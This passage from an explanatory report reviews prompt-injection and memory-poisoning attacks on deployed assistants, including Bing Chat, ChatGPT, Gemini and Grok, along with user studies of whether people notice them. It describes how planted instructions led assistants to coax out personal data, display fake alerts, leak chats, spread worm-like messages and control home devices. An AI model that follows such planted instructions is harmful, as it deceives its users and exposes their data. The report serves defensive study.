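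An assistant can also coax people into revealing personal information. One of the researchers, playing an ordinary user, asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the user mentioned being a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. It later offered a link containing the name in disguised form, which would have passed the name to whoever ran the site. The chatbot had hidden instructions to obtain the name without raising suspicion, but they did not suggest any of these questions. A government trying to identify a journalist or whistleblower might consider the name alone worth the effort.

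Distorted information is the other harm that depends on trust. The researchers got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly, slant political answers towards the user's presumed views and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. They expected such manipulation to work best when people cannot easily check the answer, for example because the source is very long or in a foreign language.

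Other attacks in the paper work regardless of what the user believes. In the mock email application, a message caused the model to forward the same instructions to everyone in the user's address book, so the attack could spread to their assistants like a computer worm. Another attack made the model collect new commands from the attacker's server before each reply. Teaching people to be sceptical does little against either attack, because the user never sees a claim to doubt.

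The paper shows that the models of early 2023 would follow planted instructions, but it has no evidence on how many people this would have fooled. The researchers played the user themselves, did not measure success rates and acknowledged that some of the chatbot's persuasion attempts were blatant. They predicted that users "might now trust a search engine's output over a phishing email" and called for studies with real users to test this.

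### Points of entry

An attacker can influence an assistant through what it reads, what it remembers, the tools it uses, or its underlying model and knowledge base. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) links the first three to assumptions that users make without noticing: that the assistant works from genuine information, that it remembers things correctly, and that its tools work as intended.

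An attacker's easiest route is through what the assistant reads, because that includes anything an outsider can publish or send. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of an attacker who emails someone at a company and hides instructions in the message. When the recipient later asks an assistant to summarise the email thread, the assistant reads the hidden instructions and sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything, and asking for a summary of a long thread is reasonable.

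Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. Greshake and colleagues exposed a mock assistant to instructions that made it save part of the attack in its notes. After they reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then read the saved text and came under the attacker's influence again. The visible effect was harmless because the instructions only made it talk like a pirate. A stored preference for a particular supplier would be much harder to notice.

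Tools give attackers another way to influence the model because their output also becomes part of its input. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an agent uses a tool that lists software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker manipulates the data so that the tool's output appears to recommend further steps. The agent takes those steps with its own credentials and leaks or deletes a project. An attacker can also alter a tool's code or the description the agent uses to decide when to use the tool.

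The remaining route is to tamper with the model itself or the documents it answers from. Tampering with training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model, but adding a document may be easier. For example, if a company's assistant answers staff questions from a shared folder of policies, someone with access to the folder could add a forged policy that allows payments to new suppliers without a phone call. Every employee who asks about payments may then receive the false rule, with a link to what looks like an official company document.

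These routes differ in how much access they require and how many people they can affect. Anyone can publish a page or send an email, but the attack works only if an assistant reads it. Corrupting a shared knowledge base or a widely used tool requires more access but can affect a whole organisation. Attackers can also combine routes. In the memory experiment, a single page could plant something in the assistant's memory that remained after the operator blocked the page. A threat model that covers only malicious websites would leave out this lasting effect.

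### "Is it done?" and "Is it safe?"

According to Li and colleagues, users reading a strange email mainly ask whether it is safe, but when they receive an assistant's work they mainly ask whether it is done.

Security training teaches people to be wary of unsolicited emails requesting some action, especially from senders they may not know. An assistant's reply has none of these warning signs. The user asked for it, it arrives when she expects it, and it concerns her own task. If an attacker has already deceived the assistant, the deception reaches her as the result of work she requested.

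Asking whether the work is done is also reasonable. A manager might ask an assistant to shortlist candidates from 80 job applicants so that she doesn't have to read 80 CVs. If she reads them all to check for hidden instructions, she saves no time. She can quickly confirm that the shortlist has five names and a reason for each, but not whether a hidden note influenced the ranking. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence overreliance* describes a similar misunderstanding, in which people may assume that the AI checked something when it did not.

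The contrast between the two frames of mind is argued for rather than measured, and it can be overstated. Many people open phishing emails without suspicion, and an assistant that suddenly asked for a bank password might well alarm its user. Someone who has an assistant find her bank's phone number, then checks it on the bank's website before dialling, is still asking whether it is safe. Li and colleagues also tested how often people notice such deception in an experiment with 303 participants. If their argument is right, the most dangerous requests are those that look like a normal part of the task, which fits Greshake and colleagues' observation about links offered as further reading.

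Delegation also changes when the user can stop an attack. The recipient of a phishing email has to do something herself, such as entering a password, and can change her mind until she does. An agent may already have sent a file to the attacker by the time it reports that the task is finished.

### Human-agent trust exploitation

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose lists of common weaknesses many software developers use, treats this problem as a distinct security risk. In December 2025 it published a list of the ten most critical risks for agents, which it describes as the work of more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The ninth, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise it in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators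 into approving harmful actions".

Sotiropoulos's slides give a slightly fuller definition, in which attackers exploit excessive trust through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations. In an example from the slides, an assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the company's policy requirements, so a payment to a supplier is safe. But an attacker has planted a false entry in the assistant's memory, which influenced the check. The employee approves the payment, and the money goes to the attacker.

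Companies often require a person to approve an agent's payments as an independent safeguard. In this example the employee is not independent, because their only evidence comes from the assistant that the attacker has compromised. The approval may make things worse, because the company's records will show that a person reviewed the payment. The employee would need evidence that the attacker could not tamper with through the assistant, such as the bank details the supplier gave when it signed its contract.

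The example also fits OWASP's separate category for memory poisoning. The two categories describe different stages of one attack. The false entry compromises the assistant, and the loss then occurs because the employee trusts the assistant. Anyone counting incidents by category therefore has to decide which stage to count.

OWASP still offers the December 2025 edition of its list for agents, so the category remains current. In August 2026 it updated its older list for applications built on language models, based partly on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection remains first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. None of the ten categories is specifically about trust. The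 closest is misinformation, which OWASP defines partly by whether false output looks credible enough to influence a decision.

Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that misinformation rose from ninth to seventh place in OWASP's ranking and excessive agency from sixth to third. Prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent such attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with specialists overestimating the risk. Victims may also mistake an attack for an ordinary error and never report it. Misinformation, by contrast, was among the most common risks in the incident data, but the category includes accidental errors, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers are responsible.

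### A break-even example

An assistant can give people false information less often than a search engine and still cause more harm if they believe it more readily. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects combine. Let $e$ be the chance that a false item reaches the user when she asks a question, and let $a$ be the chance that she acts on it if it does. The risk per query is

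$$R = e \times a.$$

Suppose a search engine shows a false result in 2% of queries and users act on 10% of the false results they see. Suppose also that an assistant passes on a false result in 0.5% of queries, but users act on 60% of those.

| Invented example | False item reaches the user | User acts on it | Risk per query | Harmful acts per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | 2,000 |
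| Assistant | 0.5% | 60% | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| Assistant at break-even | 0.33% | 60% | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| Assistant with a better filter | 0.2% | 60% | 0.12% | 1,200 |

The assistant filters out false items four times better than the search engine, but it carries 50% more risk because its users are six times as likely to act on a false item. To match the search engine's risk, it would have to filter six times better than the search engine, reducing exposure to about 0.33%. With its present filter, the risks would be equal if users acted on only 40% of false items.

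Here $a$ applies only to false items. In the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, everyone who received a wrong answer from the AI tool acted on it. If that were typical, the assistant in the example would need to reduce exposure to 0.20%, a tenth of the search engine's figure. The experiment is too small and dated to establish the right value of $a$, but it shows that 60% is not an absurdly high assumption.

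The formula also treats each query as a separate event, but one compromise can affect many queries. If an attacker plants a false preference in an assistant's memory and it influences 50 later answers, then at 60% the user acts on it 30 times on average. Or suppose 10,000 customers ask for the same bank's number on a day when the assistant has picked up a fraudulent page. About 6,000 would dial the false number, compared with about 1,000 if all 10,000 had seen the page among ordinary search results. A search engine can also mislead many people at once, but its users see other results and do not all choose the same one. A yearly average of 0.30% could be accurate without showing that a day like the one at the bank had occurred.

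Some attacks do not fit the formula. When an agent can act without approval, the second factor becomes the chance that the agent follows the attacker's instructions, and the user's caution makes no difference. Losses can also vary widely. A thousand people who book a slightly overpriced hotel may lose less in total than one person whose agent sends the contents of a mailbox to a fraudster.

By the same arithmetic, an assistant with the better filter in the table carries 40% less risk than the search engine, even though its users remain six times as likely to act on false items. Such a filter is possible in principle. An assistant can check a phone number against the bank's own website in seconds, which few customers would bother to do at a shop counter. It can recognise a misspelt web address that a hurried reader would miss, or explain that an email claiming to be from a tax office follows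 a common pattern of fraud. A person who gets an answer without opening any pages also avoids those that would have asked for card details or tried to install malware. An operator that discovers a fraudulent page can exclude it for all users at once, although anything already stored in their memories may remain.

People who are poor at spotting scams have the most to gain from an assistant. If a user acts on half of the false search results she sees, her risk with the search engine in the example is 1%. Her risk with the assistant would be 0.5% even if she acted on everything it told her. Someone who already checks web addresses carefully might be safer with the list of results.

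An assistant's filtering is likely to protect users least where an attacker has chosen the question. It works well for a famous bank, because the assistant can compare a false page with the bank's own website. A small company may have no page that clearly lists its support number, so a fraudster's page could be the only one that gives one. An assistant also has to read suspicious material to assess it. When a user asks whether an email is a scam, the email becomes part of the model's input, and the sender can include instructions intended to change the verdict.

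## What have attacks on deployed assistants shown?

Greshake and colleagues tried indirect prompt injection on the models of early 2023. In tests, researchers have since made similar attacks work on the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The clearest evidence of such attacks outside research is of ordinary businesses trying to make people's assistants remember them as trusted sources.

### ChatGPhish: a false alert inside ChatGPT

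A Firefox user opens a software project's page on GitHub and chooses the browser's option to summarise it with ChatGPT. The reply gives a genuine summary of the project, followed by a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link to click. The notice comes from an attacker rather than OpenAI. The attacker added text to the project page telling the model to end its summary that way, and the link leads to the attacker's website.

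The security company Permiso demonstrated this attack in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. Permiso got the same result from an ordinary web page it hosted itself, so the attack does not depend on GitHub. It also does not depend on a flaw in Firefox, which only passes the page's text to ChatGPT.

For the attack to work, the model had to follow instructions in a page it was only supposed to summarise, and the ChatGPT website had to display the result as if it were the assistant's own. Models write links and images in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, which the website turns into clickable links and visible pictures. The website did this for the attacker's links too, without labelling their source.

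The attack depends on trust transfer. The user trusts ChatGPT and wrongly assumes that everything in its window comes from ChatGPT or OpenAI. On the project page, the user might have ignored a notice about a ChatGPT account, because a software project has no reason to send one. Inside ChatGPT, the same words look like a message from OpenAI. Checking the address bar doesn't help, because it correctly shows ChatGPT's website.

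Permiso had earlier steered Microsoft's Copilot in a similar way, by putting instructions in an email that a user asked it to summarise. Permiso considers that web pages give attackers more opportunity than email does. Companies filter incoming email, check its links and train staff to be suspicious of it, but a malicious page only has to be somewhere the user might go.

A user can still hover over a link and see that it leads somewhere unexpected, so Permiso also had ChatGPT display a QR code. Scanning the code opens the attacker's page on a phone, so the desktop browser cannot block the address and a password manager on the computer cannot detect the wrong domain.

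Another variant required no click or scan. To display an image, the browser requests it from the server that stores it, and this request revealed the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time of the reply. An attacker who made a page for one person could use this to confirm that the person had summarised it with ChatGPT.

These tests show what ChatGPT would display, but not how many people would believe it. Permiso does not report how often the instructions worked or test them on outside users. Some people would notice that an account warning is out of place at the end of a software summary. With the researchers' own web page, ChatGPT instead put the link under a heading for additional resources. Greshake and colleagues expected links presented this way to be more dangerous, but Permiso did not compare the two presentations.

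Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April 2026, through OpenAI's programme for outside security reports. OpenAI replied the next day that the report lacked the detail needed to reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which the programme first classified as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The later classification suggests that someone else had reported the problem first. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) says that the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published its findings. Two days later, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* reported that OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem. It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed it since.

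Permiso reports no criminal use of its technique, but criminals have exploited the same trust in simpler ways. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a campaign discovered by the security company Huntress. The attackers used ChatGPT's feature for making custom chatbots to create one called "Plus 5.6", a name chosen to look like an official OpenAI model. It sent people to a fake security check that tricked them into running a command on their Windows computers. The command could install malware with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone. The attackers needed only a page on a website that people already trusted, and did not have to hijack anyone's conversation.

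### Recommendation poisoning: a company in the assistant's memory

Some web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to summarise the page. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, published in February 2026, describes companies adding a second request to this prompt, which tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it stores that claim alongside facts such as the user's preferred writing style and can use it in later conversations. Microsoft calls this form of memory poisoning AI recommendation poisoning.

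The user gets the summary she wanted. The full request is visible in the link's address and in the chat window, but she has little reason to read a message that appears to be her own.

The attack also differs from indirect prompt injection because the extra instruction reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so even a model that ignored every instruction in a web page might obey it. The attack violates the assumptions that a message sent from the user's account expresses what she wants and that whatever the assistant remembers about her preferences came from her.

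Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free software can generate such buttons, and its promoters describe it as a way to build a website's presence in AI memory.

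These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants stored the claim or how many recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft showed, using an invented website, that such a link could create an entry in an assistant's memory. But it says success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

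The figures also don't measure how common the buttons are on the web. The researchers saw only links that passed through email, and they counted each distinct prompt once, so a prompt used on ten thousand pages counts the same as one used once.

Microsoft illustrates the danger with an imaginary finance director who clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the director asks an assistant to research cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company that planted the memory, and the director's firm commits millions to a contract.

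A bias like this is harder to notice than a single false answer. Anyone who checks a false phone number can find the error, and a caller may notice it within minutes. A biased recommendation may contain no false statement. The recommended company exists and its product may work well enough, so the director never learns what an unaffected assistant would have recommended. The click that caused the bias also happened weeks earlier, and nobody would remember it. If the assistant recommends the same company again next month, that can look like independent confirmation, though both answers depend on the same stored sentence.

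Even a suspicious user would have trouble detecting the bias from her own conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaffected assistant would put a certain supplier first in 20% of its answers, and a planted memory raises this to 40%. Over five questions, she can expect to see the supplier first once without the planted memory and twice with it. But an unaffected assistant would also put it first at least twice by chance in about a quarter of such sets of five:

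$$1 - 0.8^5 - 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.26.$$

An operator that compared thousands of conversations could easily detect the difference. The user has better evidence in the assistant's memory, which most assistants let her read in their settings. Microsoft recommends checking it. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is weaker advice because the assistant giving the explanation may be compromised.

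The businesses in Microsoft's sample apparently wanted customers, but a fraudster could use the same buttons. Microsoft notes that many of the promoted websites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that treats such a site as authoritative might give extra weight to anything strangers post there, though Microsoft does not test this.

### Gemini: instructions in a calendar invitation

Bad recommendations do harm only if someone acts on them, but some assistants can take actions themselves. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, which could read a user's email and calendar, open apps on an Android phone and control appliances at home. They sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini read the titles and followed the instructions.

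In several demonstrations, nothing unusual happened until the user thanked Gemini for the list. Gemini then opened the windows, switched on the boiler or joined a Zoom call that streamed the user's video to the attacker. The user had asked a routine question, received what looked like a routine answer and had no decision to make before Gemini acted.

Google had built a safeguard that should have made this difficult. Gemini used a central model to plan the work and specialised agents to carry it out, such as one for the calendar and another for the home. The agents could not start one another or access one another's context. But the calendar agent returned its results, including the event titles containing the instructions, to the central model, the only component that could start any agent. This disproved the assumption that an agent with access only to the calendar could not affect the house.

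The researchers stole the titles of six meetings by having Gemini open a web address that contained them. In a similar test, an email caused Gemini to leak the subject line of another email.

The paper covers 14 scenarios in five classes:

| Threat class | How it works | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Instructions affect the current conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
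| Long-term memory poisoning | Instructions enter Gemini's saved memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the instructions misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | The instructions start a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on the boiler (high), turning on lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on the phone | Streaming video (critical), stealing emails (critical), a worm (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

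Nassi and colleagues describe their own tests for 11 of these. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier demonstration by another researcher, Johann Rehberger. They present the worm as an extension of the email theft, and phishing as a variation on the spam test, in which Gemini recommended investing in a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

Each rating combines the scenario's impact on the user with a score for likelihood. The likelihood score is the average of six marks from 0 to 3. By the paper's criteria, most scenarios earn 3 for needing only a laptop, 2 for requiring the skills of a computing graduate, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for requiring the target's email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare, and 2 for depending on something users do often:

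$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5.$$

A score of at least 2.4 counts as "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is to attempt and does not include how often Gemini obeyed. Phishing is rated less likely than the other scenarios because the victim has to enter personal details, so it ranks below email theft even though both have a critical impact on privacy.

The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, though only 10 of the 14 it lists, or 71%, fall in that range. Its rating for disinformation is more questionable, because Nassi and colleagues treat the harm as mainly psychological and assume no financial loss. A false support number for a bank can cost a person as much money as a phishing link.

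The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google requested 90 days to respond, and before the paper came out it added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions. In its response, Google called the techniques theoretical, although they had worked on its public products. It also said it had tested the new defences against the original prompts and many variations.

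Nassi and colleagues estimate that defences could reduce all 14 risks to between very low and medium. They rescored the attacks rather than repeating them, and the defences they assume only partly match those Google deployed. They assume an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of GPUs, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The likelihood score falls to 7/6 (about 1.17), just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If any of the six marks behind that score were one point higher, video streaming and email theft would be high risks again.

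The researchers tested only their own accounts and describe no real victims. The user's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears in their calendar. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep permissive settings, and note that a spouse, boss or colleague may already be a known sender.

### Grok: a leak the user cannot see

In August 2026 the security company Adversa showed that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, could leak private data when a user asked it to summarise a web page. The attack gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

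The page contained encrypted instructions that Grok's safety checks could not read. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) explains that Grok then decrypted the instructions with its tool for running code and followed them. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* reports that Grok sent out the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation.

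The user did not have to click on anything, and Grok gave no warning. An assistant that can contact other websites while it reads a page can also send information out, so it was wrong to assume that asking for a summary only brings information in. Malwarebytes advises people to be cautious with summaries of unfamiliar pages, but the data may already have been sent by the time the user reads the summary. Its advice not to paste passwords or financial information into chats is more useful, because it limits what an attacker can steal.

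Even the limited data in this demonstration could help a fraudster. Suppose the customer with the dead bank card mentions the problem to Grok and then asks for a summary of an unrelated page. The page's owner could learn her name, roughly where she is and that her card has stopped working. If the owner can also find her phone number, he could call her pretending to be from her bank and be quite convincing. Attackers can therefore use data from an attack that requires no trust to carry out a scam that depends on it.

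Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the next day that Grok was still leaking data. According to Malwarebytes, the researchers withheld full details because xAI had not acted. Gridinsoft found no public confirmation of a fix and no public evidence that anyone had used the attack against real users. It is unclear whether xAI has since fixed the flaw.

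Microsoft 365 Copilot had a weakness similar to Grok's. Ars Technica reports that in the same week, other researchers described an attack in which Copilot leaked a password from the user's inbox.

### How often do people encounter such attacks?

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how many people encounter it. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers in the other three cases measured what share of web pages, emails or invitations contain malicious instructions. The 31 companies Microsoft identified show that people outside research have adopted memory poisoning, but their number is not enough to estimate an individual user's risk.

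The lack of known victims is stronger evidence that an attack is rare when victims would be likely to notice it. If strangers were regularly opening people's windows through Gemini, someone would probably have noticed. But a victim of the Grok attack would see nothing to report, and a person with a planted preference might never suspect it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that those attacks are rare.

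These attacks may still be rare, because criminals have easier options. The people behind "Plus 5.6" used a misleading name and a fake security check to get malware onto computers, and scammers apparently got false phone numbers into AI Overviews just by publishing them. Attackers have little reason to develop encrypted instructions while such methods work. That could change as more people connect assistants to their email and payment accounts, because a successful attack would yield more.

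### Belief, approval and delegation

These attacks differ in what they require from the user after she makes her request. Some work only if she believes something in the reply, some only if she approves an action, and others need only the task and access she has already given the assistant.

| Attack | What the user must still do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPhish link or QR code | Follow it and enter details | Belief |
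| Recommendation poisoning | Act on the recommendation | Belief |
| False supplier payment, from Sotiropoulos's slides | Approve the payment | Approval |
| Gemini's sensitive actions, with Google's confirmations | Approve the action | Approval |
| Gemini's actions as first tested | At most continue the conversation | Delegation |
| ChatGPhish tracking image | Nothing | Delegation |
| Grok data theft | Nothing | Delegation |

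Over-reliance most directly affects attacks that depend on users believing the assistant. If fewer people follow links in false alerts, fewer lose their passwords. Users can also protect themselves without judging each alert by following a simple rule, such as never using an account link that appears in a summary. Recommendation poisoning is harder to avoid with such a rule. Rejecting every recommendation would make the assistant much less useful, and the planted ones may look no different from the rest.

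When an attack needs approval, over-reliance means approving an action because of how the assistant describes it. Most people would presumably refuse a request to open a window during a conversation about meetings, because the request is suspicious in itself, but the supplier payment looked like routine work. Since Google added confirmations, some Gemini attacks that had needed only delegation now need approval. The confirmations help only if the system flags an action as sensitive and the user understands what she is approving.

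Attacks that depend on delegation don't give the user an answer to accept or reject. The Grok attack would have taken the same data from a user who judged every answer correctly as from one who believed everything. Trust matters earlier, when users decide which accounts to connect and what to let the assistant read. Nassi and colleagues recommend reviewing these permissions and asking whether each is worth the risk. People may do this only once, when they set up the assistant, and months of good answers give them no reason to do it again.

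## Do users notice when an assistant has been turned against them?

An attack that depends on the user's belief or approval fails if the user notices it. In three experiments with compromised assistants, most people did not notice the attack. They usually accepted the harmful output, and those who doubted it rarely concluded that anyone had tampered with the assistant.

People can notice an attack to different degrees. The customer with the dead bank card might feel that the phone number in the reply looks odd, decide that it is wrong, or realise that someone is using the assistant to defraud her. Only in the last case would she have a strong reason to distrust the assistant's next answer too. Each experiment measured a different degree of noticing, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

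### Nine compromised agents

Li and colleagues argue that users ask "is it done?" more than "is it safe?" They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Of these, 87% used language models frequently or every day, and 89% had a degree. Each person played a role in three tasks, such as a manager choosing a job candidate, and worked with a different compromised agent in each. The session took about 40 minutes.

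The attacks varied widely across the nine tasks. Hidden text in a CV exaggerated a candidate's qualifications. A tampered questionnaire led a medical agent to report a dangerously high depression score. A poisoned guide for programmers caused another agent to recommend malicious software. One task had no attacker, so by the definition used here its agent was faulty but not compromised. It mentioned the user's recent heart surgery in a flight booking because it had failed to keep that task separate from an earlier medical appointment.

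The researchers also compared three warnings. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the start. A second saw a small reminder beside every reply. A third saw a dialog box that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. The researchers then asked everyone whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the output and, if so, what.

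In the disclaimer group, 8.6% of people noticed something unusual, compared with 20.0% in the reminder group and 25.0% in the alert group. Only 2.7% of the disclaimer group and 17.2% of the alert group could describe the attack correctly. The disclaimer's poor result is not surprising, because only 24% of its group had noticed the disclaimer. The alert's result is more worrying, because it was designed to stop people at the right moment and most still reported nothing unusual.

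The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | What the attack did | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Switched off the search tool and had the agent invent citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Changed "University" to "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choosing transport | Added $10 to a rival company's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent personal details to the attacker and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

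Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person rereading a cover letter can find the strange spelling in a minute. The inflated fare looks normal, so finding the error requires looking up the rival's price. This explanation is plausible, but the percentages for the alert probably represent about 20 people per task, so 15% would be only three people.

People's descriptions of their own caution did not predict how many attacks they noticed. Before the tasks, 76% said they often double-check AI output. This group noticed 8.3% of attacks, and those who said they check less often noticed 8.2%. People who were confident they could spot problems did no better than people who were not. The browsing records described earlier also showed that people opened far fewer sources than their survey answers suggested.

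The study also found that warnings could backfire. People who missed an attack often reported that their trust in such agents had increased, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. One said that an alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who missed the attacks, the average rating of how pleasant the agents were to use also rose, from 4.12 out of 5 with the disclaimer to 4.59 with the alert. Li and colleagues infer that users welcome useful interruptions, but the 4.59 came from people the alert had failed to help, and those who noticed an attack after an alert gave an average of only 3.96.

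### What the 8.6% measures

The abstract states that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks. That figure applies only to the group with the weakest warning, and the rate across all three groups was 14.1%. It also appears to count tasks, although the paper describes it as a share of people. For example, the paper reports that 6.8% of the 69 technical professionals in the disclaimer group noticed an attack. Four people would be 5.8% and five would be 7.2%, so no whole number of people gives 6.8%. But 69 people completed 207 tasks, and 14 of 207 is 6.8%. The other figures in that breakdown also fit whole numbers of tasks:

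| Warning | Tasks | Tasks in which people noticed something | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
| Reminder | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Alert | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |
| All | 909 | 128 | 14.1% |

Elsewhere the paper compares 85 people who perceived an attack with 218 who did not, so about 28% of participants seem to have noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. This is more than three times the figure in the abstract.

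The group sizes are a more serious problem. According to the description of the method, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people. The results give 183, 60 and 60, and only these sizes produce the overall rate of 14.1%. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce such an uneven split. Perhaps the researchers recruited more people for the disclaimer group at another time. If so, the groups may have differed in ways other than the warning they saw, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable.

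The paper is also unclear about when people answered the questions. It says in one place that they answered after all three tasks, but elsewhere lists noticing among the things measured during the tasks. People who answered at the end may have forgotten something odd from half an hour earlier. If they answered after each task, they would have known about the first attack before starting the second, because the sample questionnaire goes on to reveal that the output contained manipulated content. It then asks how severe the problem is. Li and colleagues conclude from these ratings that people know which tasks are risky but act no more safely. The ratings cannot support this, because people gave them after learning about the attack.

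The paper's evidence that experts are more vulnerable is also weak. Technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people under every warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. With the three warnings combined, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six, even if each task counts as a separate observation. The gap was wider in a task where the agent recommended malicious software, which no technical professionals and 8.1% of others noticed, but that 8.1% is probably only three people out of 37.

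The evidence that education gives no protection is stronger. People with a master's degree or a doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, while everyone else noticed 10.7%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people judge the quality of an agent's work but assume it did the work honestly. That could explain why a programmer would assess the code an agent wrote but overlook where its recommendation came from.

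Expertise does seem to help users notice problems in the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the automatic checks did not catch. People found and fixed the error in 28 of these 71 tasks. Beginners succeeded in 17%, intermediate programmers in 39% and advanced programmers in 57%. The errors were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, and the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the result makes it unlikely that skill generally makes people worse at spotting bad output.

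### The unknown rate of false alarms

All 303 people in the experiment by Li and colleagues worked only with agents that the researchers had set up to produce harmful output. Because nobody used an honest agent, the study cannot show how often people would have reported something unusual about harmless output, and someone who was suspicious of everything would have scored 100%.

This matters more because "unsure" counted as noticing an attack, even if the person had only found a cover letter slightly stiff. The true detection rate with the disclaimer probably lies between the 2.7% who could describe the attack and the 8.6% who reported anything at all.

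Without a false-alarm rate, it is also unclear what the alert achieved. It may have helped people tell bad output from good, or it may have just made them readier to say that something was wrong. The measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, $d'$, separates the two. Here $H$ is the share of attacked tasks in which people reported something, and $FA$ is the share of clean tasks in which they would have done the same. The values of $FA$ below are invented because nobody measured them:

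| Case | $H$ (measured) | $FA$ (invented) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 8.6% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Alert that improves judgement | 25% | 2% | 1.38 |
| Alert that only makes people more suspicious | 25% | 8.7% | 0.69 |

In the last case, the alert nearly triples the number of attacks people report without making them any better at recognising one. Correct descriptions rose from 2.7% to 17.2%, which suggests that the alert did improve recognition. However, if the alert said what was wrong with the output, some people may have just repeated it.

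False alarms are especially important when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 replies are compromised, and that a user questions 25% of the compromised replies and 5% of the honest ones. She would question 25 compromised replies and 4,995 honest ones. About 99.5% of her suspicions would be unfounded, and she would probably soon stop acting on them. An experiment in which every task contains an attack cannot show this problem.

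One way to avoid the problem is to make people choose between an honest assistant and a dishonest one, so that suspecting both gains them nothing. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) did this with an online detective game in Italian. Players questioned two AI characters about an incident such as a stolen password, knowing that one of them had permission to lie, and then chose which to shut down. They chose correctly in 235 of 415 games (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

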